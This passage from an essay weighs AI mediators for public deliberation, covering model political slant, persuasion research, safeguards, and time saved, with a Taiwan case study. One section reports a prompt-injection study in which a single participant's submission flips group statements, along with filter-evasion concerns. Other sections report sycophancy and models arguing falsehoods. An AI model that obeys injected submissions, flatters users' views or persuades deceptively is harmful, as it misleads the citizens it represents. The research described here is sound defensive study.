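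Users might learn something by reading what their delegates said and why others disagreed. Anthis and colleagues found that people's own budgets changed by an average of 13.9 percentage points when a delegate spoke for them, and by 15.4 when they took part themselves. But the experiment had no control group to show how much their answers would have changed anyway. Participants also had to pay attention because they rated each process as it went along, whereas Habermolt's users are mostly absent while their delegates deliberate. Low and Duys worry that people who stop arguing things through for themselves will get worse at it.

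Ownership of a decision matters most to the people who lose. The South Koreans who opposed finishing the reactors had at least heard the case for finishing them and had a chance to answer it. Someone whose delegate lost an argument they never saw has much less reason to accept the result. At a July 2026 workshop on AI and democracy in Seoul, 57 people voted on 33 statements. The statement with the widest agreement was that most current AI tools for cooperation will fail under real political incentives.

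## Bias, manipulation and who controls the mediator

Parties, lobby groups and ministries have a political incentive to tamper with a mediator, because they gain if a text presented as the public's view favours their position. Steering, a shift in a group's decision caused by the AI system rather than the participants, can start in three places. The model may have a political slant from its training. A participant may write a submission meant to manipulate the model. The operator, who commissions and configures the system, may set it up to favour one result. No single remedy covers all three. For example, a filter that catches hostile submissions does not stop the operator from asking a loaded question.

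### Political slant in the models

Most language models lean left when they answer political questions. *PoliticsBench* (2026) tested eight models in role-played conversations and scored them from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). Seven had averages between 19 and 39. The eighth, Grok, averaged −7.8, but its scores varied so much between scenarios that its conservative average could easily be due to chance.

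The lean also depends on who seems to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models the 500 questions from a US opinion survey on which Democrats and Republicans differ most. They changed only what the asker said about themselves, then counted how often a model's answers were closer to the Democrats' than to the Republicans':

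| What the asker said | Answers closer to Democrats' (range across six models) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 70–77% |
| "I am a progressive Democrat" (in substance) | 85–93% |
| "I am a conservative Republican" (in substance) | 14–43% |

Models are often sycophantic, which means they tell users what the users seem to want to hear. Törnberg and Schimmel think part of the measured lean is sycophancy towards an imagined academic. When they asked the models which answer an unidentified asker wanted, the models chose Democrats' favourite answer 75 percent of the time. When asked who that person was, they nearly always described a researcher, pollster or academic. A model's account of its own assumptions is weak evidence about how it works, but the change in the table doesn't depend on that account.

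The wording of a question has a similar effect. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs et al., 2026) tested ten models with pairs of questions on contentious topics in the United States, Britain and Australia. The questions in each pair differed only in politically loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Changing the terms reversed which side the model supported in 16.9 percent of pairs for models that anyone can download, and in 4.2 percent for the three closed commercial models. On average, it moved answers by about three quarters of a point on a five-point scale.

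A public body that uses one loaded term in its question could therefore bias every group's statement in the same direction. But in both experiments, the model was answering one person. A mediator also reads several people's opinions, which may outweigh the wording of the question or the model's guess about who is asking. Sycophancy is a more direct threat in tools that talk to one person at a time, such as those that interview people to brief an AI delegate.

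*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, a doctoral thesis by Gudiño-Rosero (2026), comes closer to measuring slant in group statements. AI agents modelled on Swiss members of parliament deliberated within their parties and wrote joint statements. These covered more of the range of views within each party than its official press releases did, but the improvement was mainly among left and centre parties. Gudiño-Rosero suggests that the agents may capture left-wing arguments more accurately than socially conservative ones, or that conservative parties are harder to represent because their members' views vary more.

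Slant can be cultural as well as partisan. Enríquez and colleagues cite research showing that models express values closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. They also note that training mostly on English makes models perform worse in other languages. A mediator that works acceptably in Britain could therefore misrepresent people in Nepal, and a test on British participants wouldn't reveal it.

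### Why agreeable bias is hard to see

Participants are poor judges of a system's slant when it favours their own side. In three experiments reported in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025), 3,285 people discussed political topics with chatbots, some instructed to validate the person's view and others to challenge it. People saw the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. Enríquez and colleagues call this a "bias blind spot", since the two were equally biased in opposite directions.

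The agreeable chatbots also made people more extreme and more certain, while the disagreeable ones made them less so. Rathje and colleagues traced the effect on opinions to a one-sided choice of facts, and the enjoyment people reported to validation. This suggests why the bias is hard to notice. People can usually think of an objection missing from a text that argues against their view, but a text that supports their view may leave out arguments they have never heard, and it gives them no reason to look for any.

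Research on news points the same way. In *Visual Indicators to Increase the Detection of Linguistic Media Bias* (2026), both liberals and conservatives were worse at detecting biased language in statements that matched their politics, with a small to medium effect. Noticing bias seems to offer some protection, since *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports that a model persuades people less when they think it is politically biased.

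In a group split four to one, a statement that leans towards the four will seem neutral to most of its readers, so high average ratings for fairness would be weak evidence that it was fair. An organiser would learn more from the ratings of those who disagreed with the majority, and from asking outsiders from both sides to read the statement alongside the original opinions.

### Submissions written for the machine

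A language model receives its instructions and the participants' opinions as one stream of text, and it can't reliably tell them apart. In a prompt injection attack, someone exploits this by submitting text that contains instructions for the model. Organisers can secure their servers, but they still have to accept text from participants, because the purpose of the exercise is to collect their opinions.

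Gudiño-Rosero tested how much damage one such submission can do, using opinions that participants in the Habermas Machine experiments had written on 62 policy questions. Seven fairly small language models each wrote group statements from the genuine opinions, then again after the researchers replaced one opinion with an attack. Software classified each statement as agreeing with the proposal, disagreeing with it or taking no clear side. This gave 35,521 pairs to compare.

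Statements that had taken no clear side were the easiest to change. Attacks in favour of a proposal turned 79.2 percent of them into agreement, compared with 58 percent of the statements that had originally disagreed. Attacks against a proposal turned 49.2 percent of the unclear statements and 35.3 percent of the agreeing ones into disagreement. When a group is closely divided, the model has no strong majority to follow, so it is most vulnerable to manipulation on the questions where the public most needs an honest mediator.

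Attacks that pushed the positions of right-wing unionist parties generally worked better than those that pushed the positions of left-wing parties favouring independence for parts of the UK, even though the models lean left. This may be because the original statements also leaned left and so had more room to move right.

The researchers then added defences to one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B:

| Defence | Statements whose position changed |
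|---|---|
| None | 57.9% |
| A filter that deletes suspected attacks | 47.7% |
| The filter, with each remaining opinion reduced to a position and a list of reasons | 41.6% |
| All of the above, with training to count the positions before writing | 20.2% |

The biggest gain came from training the model to reason explicitly, listing each participant's position and working out the majority before writing the statement. Giving the model a calculator instead left the rate at 29.6 percent.

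The filter caught more than 99 percent of the attacks and deleted no genuine opinions, yet nearly half the statements still ended up with the wrong position. Much of the failure must therefore come from the model's difficulty in identifying the majority's position. The comparison without defences also used only cases in which the model had originally matched the majority, so any random change counted as damage. The attacks probably explain less of the 57.9 percent than it seems, but a model this unreliable would be a bad mediator even among honest people.

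The full defence has drawbacks. It changed the position of about 15 percent of statements when nobody was attacking, and reducing opinions to lists of reasons can lose nuance. It also defines success as matching the majority. The Habermas Machine gave minorities more than their proportional weight after the critique stage, and training it with this defence could remove that effect. Gudiño-Rosero also warns that attackers can study any published filter and write submissions to get past it.

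These results don't give the failure rate of the Habermas Machine itself, which used a larger model and held elections among many drafts. Members who saw a hijacked statement could rank it last or criticise it. But all the drafts draw on the same opinions, so an attack that works on the drafting model could bias them all. Gudiño-Rosero proposes that participants check the material before the model writes a statement, but has not tested this.

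How participants are recruited also affects how easily a deliberation can be manipulated. An attacker has to be selected by lottery to join a citizens' assembly, but anyone can write to an open consultation and use a language model to do so under many names.

### What the operator controls

An operator can steer the outcome without hiding anything in a submission. Suppose a city government wants driverless taxis and commissions a mediator to consult residents. It can ask "How should the city introduce driverless taxis?", which leaves no natural place for the answer "it shouldn't". It can instruct the model to emphasise shared hopes. It can also choose whether the model maximises average approval or protects the least satisfied member, which may change the statement that gets picked. Residents might find the final text a fair account of what they had written, even though the city had decided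 much of the outcome in advance.

The same language model can persuade people of truths or falsehoods, depending on its instructions. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 3,996 Americans talked to a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers told the model to argue either for or against the theory, and allowed it to lie. It persuaded people in both directions. People who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the model as more informative and trusted AI more afterwards than those who heard the case against.

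Telling the model to use only accurate information made it far less effective at promoting conspiracies, and one model, GPT-5.2, almost entirely refused the task. This instruction is a simple and useful safeguard against lying. It would do less to prevent selective use of facts, because the city in the example could steer residents using only true statements about the benefits of driverless taxis.

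The operator also chooses the model. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared seven models in experiments with 19,145 people and found Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least. The company that supplies the model can decide which positions it will argue for, and may have a stake in the answer when the question is about AI. The charity experiment by Parisi and colleagues suggests that facilitators can steer a discussion without bad intentions.

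### How persuasive AI can be

Experiments in which AI systems are told to change people's opinions give a rough idea of what a hostile operator could achieve. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in text conversations about British policy. The humans included champion debaters, who chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. The AI still moved people's agreement 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters did, and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did.

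The advantage seems to come from volume. The AI wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of factual claims in a conversation strongly predicted how persuasive it was, and false claims persuaded about as well as true ones. People who heard more false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up.

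The effect mostly faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later. That is reassuring for elections held long after a conversation, but less so for deliberation, where groups usually vote at the end of the session.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to covert steering in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21.

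South Korea's reactor poll shows how the difference could affect a decision. The poll ended with 59.5 percent in favour of finishing the reactors. If an operator who wanted the opposite result had converted 1 percent of those supporters, support would have fallen to 58.9 percent. Converting 21 percent of them would have cut it to 47 percent and reversed the decision.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger of AI persuasion, because a chatbot can't force its users into a persuasive conversation. Tadepalli (2026) likewise argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the effects seen in experiments have not appeared in real politics. Participants in a deliberation are less protected, because they have agreed to spend an hour on one subject and to read whatever the mediator writes about it.

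Neither study tested a mediator, though. In both, an AI argued for or against a set position with one person, whereas a mediator writes for several people who disagree. In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI wrote roughly 1,800 words over six replies in a typical conversation, compared with 126 words in an average Habermas Machine statement. If people are persuaded by the volume of text, such a short statement should persuade less. But the statement describes what the group supposedly thinks, which may give it an authority that a stranger's argument lacks. The studies make it unlikely that subtle wording controls people's minds, but they can't rule out that it shifts opinions enough to decide a close vote.

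Such a shift would not always be manipulation. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. Judging a mediator's influence therefore requires a standard for how opinions ought to change.

### Comparing AI with a deliberative poll

DeliberationBench uses Fishkin's deliberative polls as its standard, so an AI system's influence on people should resemble that of balanced briefings, experts and discussion with other citizens. This avoids having to agree on which opinions are correct.

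*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, on taxes and benefits, climate, voting rules and the behaviour of chatbots. The researchers recruited 4,088 Americans, who each rated a set of related proposals from 0 to 10 before and after talking to a model. Three quarters of them discussed those proposals with one of six models, which had no instructions to persuade. The rest talked to a model about travel.

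For each proposal, the researchers calculated

shift = average rating after − average rating before

and compared it with the shift in the original poll. Suppose that a poll had moved three proposals by +1.0, +0.2 and −0.6, and conversations with a chatbot moved them by +0.5, +0.1 and −0.3. The correlation would be perfect, although the chatbot had half the effect. It would also be perfect if the chatbot had twice the effect of the poll, so the correlation doesn't show how hard a model pushes.

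In the experiment, opinions tended to shift in the same direction as in the polls. The link was statistically significant for both the chatbot proposals (p = 0.01) and the other proposals (p = 0.02), and it did not appear among people who had talked about travel. The six models had similar effects, even though people rated some as much more accurate and enjoyable than others. How much people like a model is therefore a poor guide to how it changes their views.

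The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican narrowed by 0.31 points in the polls but didn't change significantly after the AI conversations. Opinions became slightly more spread out after those conversations, although the difference from the travel group could have been due to chance. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that sycophancy kept people from converging, because a chatbot may defer to a user where a human opponent would not, but they haven't tested that explanation.

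The main objection is that organisers shape a deliberative poll. Experts choose what goes into the briefing, and Hewitt and colleagues concede that nobody can make that choice neutrally. If a briefing on energy left out a good argument against wind farms, a model that also omitted it would score well, while one that included it might score badly. Briefings and the texts used to train models may also reflect the same assumptions of educated professionals, in which case agreement between models and briefings would prove little.

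This objection is serious if models are meant to match the benchmark, but less so if the benchmark is only used to flag possible problems. Advisers with opposing views check a poll's briefing, and outsiders can read it, but no one can inspect a model's training as thoroughly. In their post for the Cosmos Institute, the researchers say they don't regard a perfect correlation as ideal, but want a correlation near or below zero to prompt an investigation. They also accept that a model could move people in the "right" direction with bad arguments, and recommend separate tests of accuracy and balance.

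DeliberationBench has so far tested only private conversations with Americans. Researchers could adapt it by randomly assigning citizens to either a deliberative poll or an AI mediator and giving both groups the same proposals and evidence. If the two groups' opinions moved in opposite directions, the organisers would know to look for the cause before anyone acted on the result.

### Safeguards

Researchers have tested some protections directly, others only in neighbouring uses of AI, and a few not at all:

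| Safeguard | Main risk | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Several independent models | Errors peculiar to one model | Useful for flagging disputed comments in a consultation; no test on group statements |
| Published instructions and logs | A biased operator | Some researchers publish theirs; no test of whether this reduces steering |
| An instruction to be accurate | False claims | Worked in conversations about conspiracy theories |
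| Audits with swapped inputs | Slant and loaded wording | Revealed large effects in chatbots; no such audit of a mediator |
| Filters and explicit counting | Hostile submissions | Cut changed outcomes by about two thirds in one small model |
| Human sign-off | All three sources of steering | People prefer statements revised after their critiques; no test against attacks |
| A right to contest | Misrepresentation | Critiques improve statements, but few users correct their AI delegates |
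| "AI-generated" labels | Too much trust in the text | No effect on persuasion |

Using several models helps only if they make different mistakes. Seven of the eight models in *PoliticsBench* leaned the same way, so averaging their outputs would keep most of that lean. All the models in the prompt-injection study were also vulnerable. An organiser would do better to choose models with known differences.

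As an example of disclosure, Anthis and colleagues published the instructions for their AI agents, which forbid them to manipulate, deceive or threaten anyone and require a short explanation with every message. Readers can judge whether such rules are fair, but they need the logs to see whether an agent followed them. A mediator's logs should include the drafts it rejected, because there is no other record of a compromise that never reached the ballot. Publishing everything in advance would help attackers, so organisers might hold back details of their filters until the process ends.

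An audit with swapped inputs would be the best test for slant in a mediator. The auditor gives it a group's opinions, then gives it a mirror image in which supporters have become opponents and the arguments are equally strong. On a scale from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), a neutral mediator that places the first statement at *s* should place the second at 1 − *s*. Any constant lean is

slant = (*s* + *s*′ − 1) / 2

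where *s*′ is the position of the second statement. If the two statements come out at 0.65 and 0.45, the mediator leans towards the proposal by 0.05. One pair proves little, because the mirrored opinions may be better or worse written than the originals, but an auditor could run hundreds of pairs in an afternoon without recruiting anyone.

Audits of a mediator's effect on people need participants, and the average change in opinion can mislead. In the reflection experiment by Li and colleagues, the overall shift in opinion was similar with and without the chatbot. But the distance between the most extreme members of a group narrowed by 0.56 points during discussion in the chatbot groups, and by 0.37 in groups that had watched an unrelated video. This may be a benefit of reflection, as the researchers think, but a system that quietly pulled everyone toward the middle could produce the same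 pattern.

Labelling AI-written text is the simplest safeguard, but it doesn't seem to make the text less persuasive. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment in which more than 1,500 Americans read messages about public policy. The messages moved opinions by almost 10 points whether the label named an AI or a human expert as the author, even though most people believed the label. Participants have a right to know that a machine wrote a statement, but organisers shouldn't expect this to make them more critical of it.

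Human sign-off has a similar weakness if it means only a final vote. The majority may not notice a slant in its own favour, and people are bad at spotting false claims. Enríquez and colleagues recommend offering several options instead of one and making AI assistance optional. Organisers could also require approval from some people who began in the minority, and have a person check the facts before the vote.

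A right to contest works only if somebody other than the operator hears the complaint. The critique stage that Tessler and colleagues tested lets members object to a sentence, but not to the question, the instructions or the choice of model. In the driverless taxi example, a resident who thinks the question is loaded would have to complain to the city that wrote it. An independent panel with members from both sides could hear such complaints and approve the question before the consultation opens. Deliberative polls use a similar advisory committee to check their briefings.

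## How much time is saved between question and decision

Independent panels, audits and fact-checks take time, so organisers who adopt these safeguards lose part of the time an AI mediator saves. How much they still save depends on where the time in a public deliberation goes. AI can clearly save some of the time people spend in sessions, but most of the wait comes before the sessions start or after they end.

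### Minutes inside the session

The Habermas Machine writes in seconds what took human mediators several minutes, but a full round on one question lasts about 15 minutes, according to Tessler and colleagues, because participants still have to do their own writing and ranking. If a human mediator needed five minutes before each of the two rankings, the round would take about 25 minutes. The machine would then make the round 1.7 times as fast, even if it wrote 60 times faster than the human mediator.

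The saving in labour is larger. At ten minutes per group, a thousand groups would need about 167 hours of human mediation for each question. Software can do the same work cheaply, and Enríquez and colleagues cite estimates that the cost of running a model of a given quality has been falling roughly tenfold a year. But a thousand human mediators working in parallel would also finish in 25 minutes, so cheap mediation saves calendar time only where organisers can't find enough mediators and groups have to wait.

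The best record for live discussion is Gelauff and colleagues' list of 54 deliberations on the Stanford platform. The scheduled time in small groups ranged from about 40 minutes per person in a Hong Kong deliberation on energy to seven and a half hours in Chile's deliberation on its constitution, with a median of 2.8 hours. People do much less in a three-hour session than in the four-day assembly that the OECD recommends, so the session is not a faster version of the assembly.

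Moving deliberation online removes some delays. Organisers no longer have to arrange travel, a venue, hotels and catering, and Gelauff and colleagues describe arranging these as a bottleneck in the timetable. The expense of meeting in person also encouraged organisers to save up several topics for one weekend, whereas an online session can take a single narrow question as soon as it comes up. Recruiting people still takes as much coordination as before. An ordinary video call would bring most of these savings without any AI.

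AI speeds up the step between the small-group discussions and the expert panel. In a deliberative poll, somebody has to merge the small groups' questions before the panel can start. Gelauff and colleagues describe a method that clusters the questions from all the groups and produces a representative set within minutes. Without it, either the participants wait or the organisers choose the questions in a hurry.

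### Why a tenfold gain can almost disappear

Computer engineers have a formula for this problem, known as Amdahl's law, because speeding up one part of a program often leaves the whole program nearly as slow as before. If AI makes a share *p* of the total time *s* times faster, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

The table applies it to a hypothetical 40-week deliberation. In one version, AI makes discussing and writing up ten times faster. In the other, there is no AI, but the government answers in half the time.

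| Stage | Weeks at present | With AI | With a faster official response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing the question | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Recruiting | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Learning | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Discussing and writing up | 8 | 0.8 | 8 |
| Official response | 16 | 16 | 8 |
| **Total** | **40** | **32.8** | **32** |

Discussing and writing up take 8 of the 40 weeks, so *p* is 0.2. With *s* at 10, the overall speed-up is 1 / (0.8 + 0.02), or 1.22. If AI did this work instantly, the speed-up would be only 1.25, and the government could save as much time by answering in 8 weeks instead of 16. To halve the total time, AI would have to speed up stages that make up more than half of it.

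The formula also leaves out the time it takes to buy and check the software. In this example AI saves 7.2 weeks, so if procurement and an audit took eight weeks, the first deliberation would last 40.8 weeks, slightly longer than without AI. If a city used the same approved system for five deliberations, the eight weeks would be spread across them and each would take an average of 34.4 weeks.

However, the stages can overlap. A government that drafts a law while citizens are still deliberating can save months that no mediator could save. Something like this seems to have happened in Taiwan.

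### Taiwan's assembly on online fakes

In 2024, fakes, including forged videos of celebrities, were spreading online in Taiwan, many of them in scam advertisements. Audrey Tang, the digital minister at the time, says the country could not use top-down censorship, so officials asked the public what to do. Taiwan had a new law less than four months after the resulting assembly. Tang presents this as a success for AI that "only facilitates".

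The assembly was a deliberative poll about how large platforms should use AI to deal with false content. Its official account is the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly*. Seven experts met on 6 February to advise on the briefing materials. The government sent 200,000 text messages to random numbers and got 1,760 valid responses. From these responses, the organisers chose a sample that matched the population by gender, age and region, but not by education, and 88 percent of the participants had at least a college degree. On the afternoon of 23 March, 447 people joined 44 online groups for two hours of discussion and a session with experts.

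AI on the Stanford platform moderated and transcribed the discussions. Tang says in a speech on archive.tw that AI also helped turn the discussions in 45 rooms (one more than the ministry counts) into a report on the same day, which usually takes days. People did the rest, including choosing the policy options, answering the participants' questions, negotiating with companies and passing the law.

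The same-day report saved very little of the total time. The law passed 157 days after the experts' meeting. If the report had taken five days and delayed every later step by the same amount, the total would have been 162 days, so AI would have shortened the process by about 3 percent. The actual saving may be smaller, because the ministry's follow-up meeting with technology companies took place 25 days after the assembly. Officials could have waited five days for the report and still held that meeting on the same date.

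A same-day report can also let participants react to it before they leave. Tang says about 400 people voted that day and more than 85 percent agreed with "the final bundle of policy". But the ministry describes a survey on separate proposals and gives no figure for a bundle. Support for the proposals ranged from 56 to 90 percent, and for most of them it fell during the deliberation.

Two of the figures near 85 percent also show that high agreement can leave a question unsettled. The first agenda question was whether to rely on self-regulation by platforms or on government supervision. Afterwards, 85.3 percent agreed that platforms should bear "primary responsibility" for improving the integrity of information, and 86.2 percent agreed that the government should. At least 71.5 percent must therefore have agreed with both. The participants wanted somebody to act, but on this evidence they had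 not chosen who should lead.

### When the clock started in Taiwan

Whether Taiwan moved quickly depends on the starting date. The cabinet, the Executive Yuan, issued its first "next-generation" anti-fraud guidelines in July 2022. By the time it approved the new bill on 9 May 2024, the government had recently amended five other laws to fight fraud, according to the Executive Yuan's *Next-generation anti-fraud strategy guidelines, version 1.5* (2024). The Taipei Times (2023) reported in April 2023 that officials were drafting a bill to require people who advertise investments to use their real names.

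The public had also had earlier chances to discuss AI. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *The moda hosts online citizens’ deliberative assembly* mentions workshops in Taipei and Tainan in August and September 2023, though they covered AI's effects on society in general. After the assembly, on 17 April 2024, the ministry met Meta, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and other companies to discuss how to identify AI-generated content. The legislature passed the Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act on 12 July, according to Focus Taiwan's *Anti-fraud act clears legislative floor* (2024).

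| Starting point | Date | Time until the Act passed |
|---|---|---|
| First "next-generation" guidelines | July 2022 | About 24 months |
| Report that a real-name rule for investment adverts is being drafted | April 2023 | 15 months |
| Public workshops on AI | August–September 2023 | About 10 months |
| Experts meet to prepare the assembly | 6 February 2024 | 157 days |
| Assembly | 23 March 2024 | 111 days |
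| Meeting with technology companies | 17 April 2024 | 86 days |
| Cabinet approves the bill | 9 May 2024 | 64 days |

The Act took effect on 31 July, but advertising platforms still had to wait for the detailed rules. The Ministry of Digital Affairs (2024) released its criteria for deciding which platforms were above "a certain scale" on 16 September, 177 days after the assembly.

The 111 days between the assembly and the Act were quick for any legislature, but they came at the end of a campaign that had been running for almost two years. Taiwan had also already made internet companies and social media platforms jointly liable for some kinds of scam, as Wei-Ping Li explained in *Too good to be true* (April 2024). A government starting from nothing couldn't expect to match that pace by holding a similar assembly.

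### What the assembly changed

Tang says of the participants' proposals, "We translated those ideas into law." The ministry is more cautious, saying that the bill will "correspond" to what the public and the companies said, and that the rule on labelling deepfakes in advertisements is in line with public expectations. Both of these descriptions could be true even if the assembly did not change the bill.

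Support for making platforms require labels or watermarks on AI-generated content was 92.2 percent before the discussion and 89.7 percent afterwards, so an ordinary opinion poll would have given the government much the same answer sooner. Support fell much more, from 83.1 to 55.6 percent, for requiring platforms to disclose the algorithms they use to analyse content, so any influence on the law may be easier to detect there. If a draft from before 23 March had contained a broad duty to disclose algorithms and the cabinet had dropped it by May, that would be good evidence that the deliberation had mattered. Comparing the drafts would be a better test than noting that the final law agreed with views most people already held.

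Tang also says that impersonation scam adverts fell by more than 94 percent within 12 months of the law taking effect. Such a large fall suggests that the new rules had some effect. But the Act was one of four anti-fraud measures passed on 12 and 16 July, according to the Ministry of Justice's *打詐四法三讀，展開打詐新篇章* (2024). Together they increased penalties and gave investigators new powers. The fall therefore can't show how much any one rule achieved, and it is even weaker evidence of how much the assembly or its software contributed.

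The assembly may have helped in ways that can't be seen from the dates. Politicians who know that a cross-section of the public wants stricter rules may find it easier to resist lobbying by platforms. But that benefit would come from asking the public, and a poll with human moderators could have provided it too.

### Twenty years for kidneys

The American reform of kidney allocation was slow, whereas Taiwan's law was fast. The old rules considered how long patients had been waiting and how many extra years of life a transplant would probably give them. Critics doubted that this was fair and asked whether it recognised that some patients' needs were more urgent than others'. Tessler and colleagues quote the scholar David Robinson, who concluded that "People were heard."

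Tessler and colleagues don't divide the 20 years into stages, so their account can't show how much time AI would have saved. The speed-up formula gives some idea of what would have been necessary. Finishing in ten years with a tool that works ten times faster would require

(1 − *p*) + *p*/10 = 0.5, so *p* = 0.56

More than 11 of the 20 years would have to have been spent on work the tool could do. Collating comments is unlikely to have taken that long. If staff had spent eight weeks sorting comments after each of ten rounds of feedback, the sorting would have taken about a year and a half. Removing all of it would have made the reform 1.08 times as fast.

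The two cases also differ in how much people disagreed. Before the discussion began, nearly everyone in the Taiwanese assembly already wanted platforms to do more about fakes. In the kidney reform, any new formula would make some patients wait longer, because each organ could go to only one person. An AI mediator might have helped doctors, patients and advocates find a compromise in fewer rounds, which would have saved much more time than faster paperwork. The Habermas Machine experiments give some reason to hope so, since groups preferred the statements revised after their critiques, but the participants had much less at stake than patients waiting for a kidney.

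### The official response

Once a public body has recommendations, it has to decide what to do with them. Weinberg, writing for the Carnegie Endowment in May 2026, argues that the tools for large-scale deliberation already exist and that the obstacles are "political and bureaucratic". He says public bodies lack staff who understand AI, workable rules for buying it and the ability to audit it. He would invest in these, and in public platforms and common standards, before investing in more capable AI.

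In his account of how a purchase typically goes wrong, an institution with few technical staff writes a loose specification, and the vendor interprets it liberally. The contract contains accountability clauses that nobody can enforce in practice. The institution then waives its right to audit the algorithm, or exercises it poorly. Unlike election technology, these systems have no international standard or certification scheme that buyers could rely on instead. A city can therefore buy quickly and lose control of the system, or spend months doing the checks itself. A shared certificate would save more time than a faster model, because cities would no longer have to repeat the same audit.

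AI can sometimes make up for a shortage of staff. Weinberg reports that Fort Collins, Colorado, used it to analyse more than 4,000 long responses about a bitterly disputed land-use question, which he thinks a municipal government could not have done before. Without AI, officials would probably have read only a sample, so the benefit in a case like this is a more complete reading rather than a faster one.

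Faster consultation can also slow the last stage. Suppose a ministry has enough staff to answer four sets of recommendations a year and receives four. If AI makes consultations so cheap that the ministry receives eight a year instead, four will be unanswered at the end of the first year and eight at the end of the second. A new set would then wait two years before anyone looked at it, so the assembly's members would wait longer for an answer even though they had finished their work sooner.

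Governments did act in some well-known cases. HennyGe Wichers's *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* describes the 99-member Irish Citizens' Assembly, whose recommendations on abortion helped break a political deadlock and won the support of about 66 percent of voters. South Korea finished its two reactors after its deliberative poll. These cases are famous partly because they succeeded, so they can't show how often governments follow an assembly's advice. According to Weinberg, critics of such processes repeatedly say that the official response is opaque or absent.

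Even a reliable adoption rate could overstate an assembly's influence. Taiwan's assembly would count as a success because the law matched several of its conclusions, but the government had been moving in that direction since 2022. An assembly that got the government to adopt one unwelcome recommendation would have had more influence than one that made 50 the government already agreed with. Researchers could correct for this by asking officials to record their plans before the assembly meets, then counting only the changes from those plans.

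Weinberg suggests using AI to trace what happens to recommendations. Organisers and independent auditors could compare the recommendations with later laws and decisions, record which ones officials discarded, and publish the results on a dashboard. This would make it harder to ignore a recommendation quietly, though a minister could still do so openly. A fixed deadline for a written answer would probably do more to shorten the wait. The OECD already recommends that authorities commit in advance, and adding a date to that commitment would be easy.

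### Whether people can think faster

Deliberation may take some time that can't be saved without damaging the result. Enríquez and colleagues support AI-assisted deliberation, but they call deliberation "inherently slow" because people have to understand unfamiliar views, revise their own and work out what they can accept. In their view, compressing that work sacrifices the change in people's preferences that gives deliberation its democratic value. They think AI should make information easier to get but leave the deliberative work alone, and they recommend adding some friction so that people don't simply accept AI-generated conclusions.

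Weinberg warns that a government with a deadline could, for example, put 50,000 responses through an AI system in 48 hours and get a tidy report. But nobody would have gone through the back-and-forth over the material that helps people understand one another's reasons.

Wichers's objection is more about making agreement the goal, which Palomo Hernández also criticises, than about speed. Wichers draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who thought that values such as liberty and equality can conflict irreconcilably. On this view, politics should let people lose a decision and reopen the argument later. She prefers tools that gather views and leave the judgement to politicians. Before Japan's 2026 lower house election, Team Mirai's chatbot answered more than 38,000 questions from voters and collected over 6,000 suggestions. The party then decided for itself to side with the minority who doubted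 the popular promise to cut consumption tax, and voters could reward or punish it for that.

Her argument allows quick decisions as long as people can revisit them. Taiwan's legislature amended its fraud law on 30 December 2025, less than 18 months after passing it. According to the Taipei Times (2025), the changes lowered the threshold for high-value fraud from NT$5 million to NT$1 million and let the authorities tell banks to flag suspicious accounts. A quick law with a date for review may serve the public better than a perfect one passed years later. Deciding quickly and revising later works less well when the first decision is hard to undo, as with a half-built reactor.

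Supporters of AI mediation can also reply that much of the delay is administrative, such as a clerk taking three weeks to sort comments or an organiser struggling to find a hotel, and doesn't help anyone reflect more deeply. AI could sort the comments overnight without shortening the discussion. Enríquez and colleagues would accept this, since they want AI to synthesise large numbers of contributions, so the remaining disagreement is mostly about which tasks are clerical.

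Removing every delay between question and decision would also remove some of the time people use to think, and it can be difficult to tell which delays those are. Someone who sorts 500 comments by hand learns what people are worried about, and would not learn this if software did the sorting. Members may use the week between two sessions to talk to their families or to notice a flaw in an argument they had liked. Gelauff and colleagues found that informal conversations over coffee and meals build a mutual understanding that they have not managed to reproduce online.

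AI can make some minutes of deliberation more productive, so the claim that thinking can't be compressed is too strong if it means that only the number of hours matters. In the reflection experiment, everyone had seven minutes to prepare, but those who spent them with the chatbot later had better discussions. This doesn't show that three hours with AI can achieve as much as 12 without it. The charity experiment suggests that very short sessions leave little room for improvement, because a facilitator's questions used up time that groups needed for the decision.

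### Measuring what is lost

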